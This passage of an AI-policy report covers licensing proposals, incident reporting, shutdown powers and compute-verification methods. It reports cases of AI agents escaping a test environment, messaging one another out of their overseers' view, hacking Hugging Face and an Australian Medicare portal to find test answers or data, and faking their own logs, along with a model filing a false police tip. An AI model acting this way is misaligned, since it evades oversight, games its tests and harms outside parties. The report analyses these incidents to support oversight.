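| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Reports by private verifiers | No release without approval | Once there are verifiers and criteria for approval |
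| SAFE AI Act (draft) | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Tests by government staff inside companies | The Secretary can block a release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three and its 18-month delay the biggest problem. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold during the delay. But an earlier start date would not be enough to produce a working system. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gave the Energy Department 90 days to start its testing programme, far less time than UK AISI has needed to build its tests. Congress could shorten the actual delay by paying for testers and secure facilities before it passes the rest of the legislation.

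All three proposals will have to be reintroduced, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still lists the July FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Senate negotiators have worked separately on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Unlike the three bills, it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

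### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

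The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

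Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. Because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or models, and the draft would override some state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules.

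Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

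The June restriction helps explain the court requirement. Anthropic lost two models because of a letter that gave no details of the security concern, and a judge would have asked for some. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But a company with a grievance against the government wrote these safeguards, and they protect developers much better than they protect the public. Congress could keep the court requirement but tell the court to weigh harm to both developers and the public, and it could let the department order a short suspension while the court hears the case.

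### What California and New York already require

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, does not require models to be approved. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report in which they summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers.

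New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator, and large developers must file information about their ownership with that office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both states count deaths and damage only if they come from a single incident. A model that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents would not meet the definition.

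These laws supply some of what Alder needed, including a definition, published evidence and a confidential channel, but they let each developer set its own standard. California nearly went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

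The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the lighter approach as a way to gather evidence while companies still know more than officials do. It also concludes that California will have to strengthen its system of evaluators. The state received recommendations on 18 November 2026 that cover the gaps in both standards and independent assessors, but they are not binding until the legislature or an agency acts on them.

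### China's filing system

China has the closest thing to an operating licence for AI models. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but in practice a company waits for approval before it launches a chatbot to the public. The regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

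Applicants know fairly precisely what they must show. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks and requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and officials then test the model too. But one Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that it failed at first for no clear reason, asked competitors what to change, and needed months to pass.

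China could set pass marks because most of the standard deals with content, especially political content. Officials can judge whether an answer is acceptable by reading it, but nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the model would escape control. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

The dates of China's three main sets of algorithm rules only partly support the popular explanation that the country regulated chatbots quickly because it already had an algorithm registry. The regulator opened the registry in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. The registry had a form, a website and a deadline of 30 working days, and the 2023 measures refer companies to that procedure.

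| Rules | Public draft | In force | Time taken | Registry open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months | No |
| "Deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content) | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months | From the second month |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | Yes |

The generative AI rules were the fastest, but the deepfake rules were the slowest, even though the registry was open for most of that time. Political urgency after ChatGPT and the regulator's power to issue binding rules without a legislative vote probably mattered at least as much as the registry. The registry let officials receive applications but gave them no way to judge a chatbot, and the detailed test standard arrived six months after the rules took effect.

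### How mature is each part?

| Part | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Size thresholds in use with legal force in some states; the acts that need approval on paper | In use with legal force, for public services |
| Standard | On paper | In use with legal force, mainly for content |
| Form for evidence | Published reports in use with legal force in California, without a common format | In use with legal force |
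| Assessors | Evaluators chosen by developers in use voluntarily; accredited ones on paper | Self-assessment and official tests in use with legal force |
| Secure filing | In use with legal force in California for some documents; federal system on paper | In use with legal force |
| Deadlines | 30-day review in use voluntarily | In use with legal force, though approval can take months |
| Appeals | Ordinary courts in use with legal force; a fast specialist panel on paper | General administrative law only |
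| Rules for changes | On paper | Duty to update a filing in use with legal force |

### The case against licensing

Delay is the most obvious drawback. During the review, nobody outside it benefits from the model, including people who would use it to repair software. The length of the delay depends largely on staffing. A 30-day review is short compared with the lag between closed and open-weight models, which was four to seven months on cyber tasks in July, but it may feel long to a developer whose closest rival has just received approval. Letting trusted defenders use the model during the review would further reduce the harm from delay.

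Critics also say that licensing favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors, and OpenAI's early support for it did not ease that suspicion. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act answer that it applies to only a handful of companies. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin says that start-ups could keep building products without the red tape. That is a good answer for most small firms, which will never train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but a weaker one for a firm about to cross that threshold, which would face its first review against competitors who have been through several. Published criteria and a fixed fee would help such a firm.

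The objection that no agreed safety standard exists is harder to answer, because it is true. AEI regards compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet, and giving CAISI more money to run tests would not create them. By contrast, campaign groups organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders in a September letter for binding standards written by the government, with compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

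Private verifiers don't have the missing tests either. Competition might encourage them to invent some, but if developers choose and pay them, it might equally produce the cheap audits that Bullock fears. A government that wants to start soon could set different licensing rules for each type of risk. For cyberattacks, where tests are good enough to compare models, it could refuse any model that scores below a pass mark. For biological weapons and loss of control, it could require developers to submit their evidence in a standard format, and refuse a model if that evidence shows a serious danger. Approval would then mean that officials had found no reason to stop the model, and they would have to avoid calling it safe.

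## Could a regulator learn of an incident and have a model stopped?

To learn of an incident, a regulator depends on someone noticing what a model did and telling the right official, whereas developers go to a licensing office themselves because they need its approval. In three well-documented cases from 2026, it took between ten days and nearly three months for anyone outside the company to learn that its model was responsible.

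### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident?

Hugging Face runs a large public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems and obtained some private data and credentials. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that warning signs had appeared inside the company almost two months earlier.

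| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | One OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders were unaware of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion |
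| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but nobody had identified the model |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. A regulator who wanted to stop the model that day would not have known which developer to contact.

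OpenAI made the connection within a day of its security alert, but the alert came eight days after the attack began. The company was not running its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That comparison favors the current monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

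OpenAI admits that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two groups agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. The date limit excluded the period in May when an earlier stop might have been possible.

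### Did any law require a report?

A regulator probably could not do this. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving their internal models. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena doubt in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident clearly qualified.

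Three of SB 53's four categories of incident require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might meet the first two conditions, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. The third condition, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, was harder to meet for an attack that injured nobody.

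On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is stronger evidence that the models deceived OpenAI than that the risk of catastrophe was higher. Illinois and New York define a critical safety incident the same way, and New York's law was not yet in force.

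OpenAI says it spoke to law enforcement and other authorities anyway, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

SB 53's definition is circular in practice, because a developer only has to report an incident if it shows a higher risk, but officials may need the report to judge whether it does. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt. When a full report would interfere with the response, a short notice could come first. A wider duty would produce more reports of minor incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services says the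 law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But short notices take little effort to write, and officials could choose which ones to follow up.

### Medicare and the Philadelphia police

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

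OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

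OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the choice of a general mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He ordered an urgent review of how Australia responds to such incidents.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

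Hugging Face has skilled security staff and noticed its intruders within days. In the other two cases, the affected agencies learned what had happened only because a developer searched its own records and told them.

### Would shorter deadlines help?

Lawmakers have chosen quite different deadlines for reporting incidents. Some laws are already in place, and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the bill would also give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases.

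| Rule | Deadline for the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after learning of the incident | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary code |
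| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days after discovery | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days after becoming aware | Proposed |

These periods start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't make detection faster. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. A 15-day deadline would have given it until 27 August to report the breach, 69 days after the event. A 72-hour deadline would have ended 12 days earlier, on 15 August.

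A law also has to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. If OpenAI "discovered" the problem when one team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, a 15-day deadline would have expired a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If it discovered the problem with the security alert on 19 July, the deadline would have been 3 August, after the company had already told the public. Legislators could start the period when any employee with safety or security duties learns of the event, which would give companies a reason to pass warnings on.

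The regulator also needs to be ready to receive the report. A monitored address, a duty officer and an agreed list of agencies to inform would have saved Australia most of the nine days, and they cost very little.

### The records an investigator would need

Even when state law does require a report, Arnold and Llerena note that the report need contain little more than a date and a short summary. Their questions and those of Covino and colleagues suggest a much longer list:

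- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- its instructions and written reasoning
- a log of its actions and network connections
- the accounts, credentials and outside systems it reached
- internal alerts and messages showing which employees knew what, and when

Developers would have to keep the logs where the model cannot alter them, since OpenAI's agents faked some of theirs. An investigator could also compare the logs with the victim's records. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed its side of the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might never have found the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found up to 54 days after it happened.

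Hugging Face used AI to analyze the attack data in hours rather than the days it would normally take. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A regulator would need a similar model set up beforehand, or an agreement with a developer to use a model without those safeguards.

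Companies will hesitate to hand over records that reveal trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses. California has partly addressed this by exempting incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

### Who can stop a model, and how fast?

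| Action | Who can do it | Speed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training or testing | The developer | OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the alert | In use voluntarily |
| Restrict users | The developer, or anyone reselling access | Quick for known accounts, slow if the developer must first check identities | In use voluntarily |
| Withdraw a service | The developer, by choice or under an order | Hours in June 2026 | In use with legal force, though the American legal basis is disputed |
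| Cut off compute | The cloud provider or data centre owner | Probably minutes to hours once the provider knows which machines to stop | On paper as an emergency tool for AI |
| Recall an open-weight model | Nobody | Not possible | No working method |

Developers have the most precise controls. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. OpenAI (2026) reported that after the July attack it deactivated the research model mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

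A program that a model has left on an outside service could keep running after the model is stopped, so the regulator would have to contact that service too. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used accounts on four outside services, one of them to relay traffic and another to store data.

If a developer refused to act or had lost control, a regulator might turn to the cloud provider. The provider can suspend an account or switch off machines, but it may not know which machines run the dangerous model. Suspending the whole account could also disable a hospital's software or the monitoring tools that staff need to understand the incident. Some developers offer their models through several cloud companies, so one order may not be enough. If a developer owns its data centres, the regulator has no outside provider to ask.

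Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so this power might not apply to an unreleased research model.

None of these measures can recall an open-weight model, because downloaded copies run on machines the developer cannot reach or identify. A cloud provider can cut off customers it knows are running the model, but anyone with enough chips can run it privately. Taking down the official download page slows the model's spread, so it is most useful in the first hours. A takedown also affects defenders, who may use open-weight models themselves, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

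### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shutdown bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, but their draft was dated 13 July, three days before the attack became public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). This is close to the pattern Kingdon described, in which a proposal is ready before an event creates a problem it can be applied to.

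The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of compute. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop running a model
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts
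- shut the model down

DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure too.

DHS could order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The others are sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from monitoring, and loss of control. These don't require physical harm, so DHS could act before there were casualties.

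The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, tell users, and confirm that it had obeyed, and DHS would have to verify that it had. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

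This procedure is much clearer than the one behind the June restriction, but it might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the models left the controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in one, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The list of required controls also doesn't mention training, although agents had already reached the internet during training runs. Congress could fix both problems by covering any action against an outside system and explicitly mentioning training.

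DHS would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because CISA lacked early access to Mythos, it would probably need help from CAISI or the developer to judge whether a model was out of control. The bill also includes no way to stop copies of an open-weight model.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, also contained a shutdown requirement, but its author, Scott Wiener, left that requirement out of SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The federal bill, like the licensing proposals, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

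It is unclear whether any government has rehearsed a shutdown order. CISA held two exercises with companies in 2024 on responding to AI security incidents, but they focused on sharing information. A useful rehearsal would test whether officials can reach the right engineer on a weekend, whether the engineer can confirm that the order is genuine, and which essential services fail when the model stops. The weekend test matters because the June restriction arrived after five o'clock on a Friday, and validation of the Medicare warning didn't begin until after a weekend.

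### Pauses that companies chose

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some AI training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. New safeguards increased the compute needed for some training by an average of 20%.

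OpenAI said the changes were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also judged that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. That rule, written in advance, gave OpenAI a reason to stop, but OpenAI still decided for itself whether Astra had reached that level.

Anthropic delayed training and releasing models without an incident prompting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

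These decisions show that a large developer can halt expensive work for at least a few weeks without going out of business. They are weaker evidence about what would happen under a government order, because each company chose the timing, kept its other research going and could restart when it liked. A longer halt would cost more, especially if rivals kept training. Outsiders also rely largely on the companies' own accounts of what they stopped.

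## Could companies or countries prove that they are keeping to a limit?

A competitor deciding whether to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's pause would want better evidence than the company's own account, and a rival government would insist on it.

If an operator, meaning the company or country that runs the chips, let the other side watch everything the chips do, it would expose its models, training data, code and customers' conversations. Verification researchers are therefore looking for ways to prove one narrow fact about a data centre without revealing anything else.

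Verification proposals concentrate on chips because frontier AI needs them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, describes two approaches: controlling where chips go, and changing their design to help with monitoring. Several newer proposals would instead attach equipment to chips already in data centres.

### What would an operator have to prove?

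Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, builds such equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that an operator might want to prove:

- This data centre only runs models and does not train them.
- The model running here is the one that passed certain tests.
- This training run is using the agreed code and data.

The claim that a data centre only runs models is weaker than it seems, because the operator could still use the data centre to produce synthetic data for training a new model. In the earlier worked example, producing that data took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, all of which could be done there without making the claim false. A useful rule would also have to cover what the outputs are for.

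Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say a verifier has to confirm two things: that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They add that a rule can be easy to verify and still do nothing about the danger that led to it.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Most of the current engineering work is on recomputation. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a version for existing data centres. This is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. It assumes the worst case, in which two hostile governments, each helped by all its companies, try to cheat and to steal each other's secrets. The system would work like this:

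1. Optical splitters copy all the data entering and leaving a group of chips to a device called a network tap.
2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data change at all. The verifier receives only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the content. The operator keeps the data and a list of the tasks they belong to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the data behind them. If the operator has altered the data, the hash no longer matches.
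4. In a sealed room at the data centre, three sets of computers rerun the declared task and compare the result with the recorded one. One set comes from the operator, one from the verifier and one from a third party.
5. The computers check whether the task was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. If all three sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The data stay inside.

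Each side checks the results on its own chips, so neither has to trust the other's. Both sides need to inspect the parts that control where data can go, but these are simple components such as glass fibre splitters.

Some of the equipment is already in ordinary use. The Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the hardwired filter that Cankaya wants for removing hidden messages from the traffic. The design is meant to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet tested those targets with a working system.

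A rerun also has to reproduce the original result exactly or closely enough to rule out cheating. AI chips round numbers off as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. With this method, Cankaya reproduced the output of a model with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

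Training is harder to check than everyday use. A few hundred chips can answer customers' requests on their own and send out little except text. A large training run spreads across a whole cluster, so the network taps must either surround the entire cluster or handle the enormous traffic between its chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The tap cannot directly prevent secret work inside, but it makes it harder to get the results out unrecorded. An operator might still try to send data past it, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be kept below about a thousand bits a second, though not stopped completely. At that speed, a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take about a hundred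 years to send, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The taps could therefore prevent a secretly trained model from being sent out, but could not stop someone from asking it a few questions.

The sealed room is one way to keep the rerun confidential. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also considers having the operator do the rerun inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or replacing the rerun with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything about the secret data that went into it.

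### How much work has to be rerun?

The verifier needs to rerun surprisingly little, provided that the operator has declared everything. Suppose a data centre declares a million tasks in a month, 300 of the declarations are false, and the verifier reruns 1% of the tasks at random. Each false task has a 99% chance of escaping, so all 300 escape with a probability of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one is:

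1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

| False tasks | Chance of catching at least one when rerunning 1% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

By the same formula, if 1% of all tasks are false, 300 random checks also have a 95% chance of catching at least one, however large the data centre is.

A single detection is enough to expose a cheat who has to stay hidden. Cankaya takes a rule for deterrence from cryptography research, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. The penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but almost four times as large if the chance is 26%.

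Sampling works best against the largest violations. The training run in the earlier example, with 50,000 chips running for 60 days, used 72 million chip-hours. If an operator disguised all of them as permitted work, a verifier that reran one chip-hour in ten million would have a 99.9% chance of catching it.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The operator has declared all its chips and all their work.
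- It committed to its records before the verifier chose the sample.
- It could not predict the choice.
- The tasks are of similar size, so a cheat cannot pack everything into a few large ones.
- A rerun always exposes a false declaration.

If a rerun exposed only half of the false declarations, the 95% chance of detection would fall to 78%. Reruns of honest declarations can also fail because of a software error or a faulty chip. If that happened once in 1,000 reruns, the 10,000 reruns in the example would produce ten false alarms a month. Treating each one as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheat blame a false declaration on a technical error.

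Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, but checking only a sample of requests makes them more practical. In one test, a single chip needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one request correctly. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips producing such proofs could check a fleet of 200,000 chips. If a day's proofs all succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. But a fleet of that size would handle about 17 billion requests a day, so nearly 5 million could still have broken them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) warns that an operator can pass such proofs using little compute with a "hollow" model.

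The hardest assumption to defend is that the operator has declared everything. If an operator lists its chips as idle while they are training a model, the verifier has nothing to rerun, so it needs an independent measure of how hard the chips are working.

### Measuring the power supply

A chip's electricity use gives some indication of what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Without needing examples of cheating, software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, then flagged anything that looked different.

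The software flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which the chip was training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between permitted work and training, the software detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

This is a very good result for one chip, but false alarms could make the software hard to use in a large data centre. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm. The software also has to learn from complete and honest recordings of permitted work, and Kimpson found that incomplete or corrupt recordings can undermine the method.

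Power readings could also set an upper limit on hidden work, since computing takes energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives such a limit but leaves open how well sensors can constrain an operator who is trying to cheat. The start-up Lucid Computing aims to estimate computation from power to within 10%, but in the earlier example of 50,000 chips, a 10% error is about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to hide a training run at the EU's threshold.

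### Checks inside the chip and limits on its connections

Some AI chips already have a secure area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine. It then computes a hash of the model and code it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key. A verifier who trusts the key can compare the hash with the one for an approved model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use this to test a model together without either seeing the other's secrets.

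Companies already use these features to protect data on rented machines. Rival states have less reason to rely on them, because the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. Baker and colleagues think checks built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but operators might have to replace insecure chips first. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on making complex chips that two rival states can both trust.

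Another option is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared task or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

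A simpler approach is to make the prohibited work impractical. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but chips that run a model for customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing chips into small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to the outside.

Training can require far more bandwidth than sending text. Suppose each step of a training run requires a group to send an update of 800 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of 400 billion parameters. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, one step would take about 22 hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The same connection could carry millions of words every second.

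Such a limit could become less effective because new training methods need to exchange less data. Models that take in video could also weaken it, because they need much faster incoming connections, which an operator could use to load other things. The limit does not stop a group from training a small model by itself or slightly retraining a large one. It would be most useful against the largest training runs, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a cable.

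### Emptying the memory

An operator could also keep a secret model or a half-finished training run in memory and return to it after an inspection. In a memory wipe, the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory, then asks the operator to read them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so the operator can answer correctly only if it has overwritten everything else. The verifier also times the answers or disconnects the machines from one another so that they can't fetch the numbers from elsewhere.

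Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes to wipe the main memory of a group of chips and hours to wipe its solid-state drives. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports difficulties in first tests on a set of Nvidia H200 chips. One is that users cannot see exactly how the devices arrange their memory, so it is hard to be sure that the numbers have filled all of it. A wipe also shows only what is in the memory at that moment, so the verifier needs taps or guards to track what the operator loads afterwards.

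### An AI as the inspector

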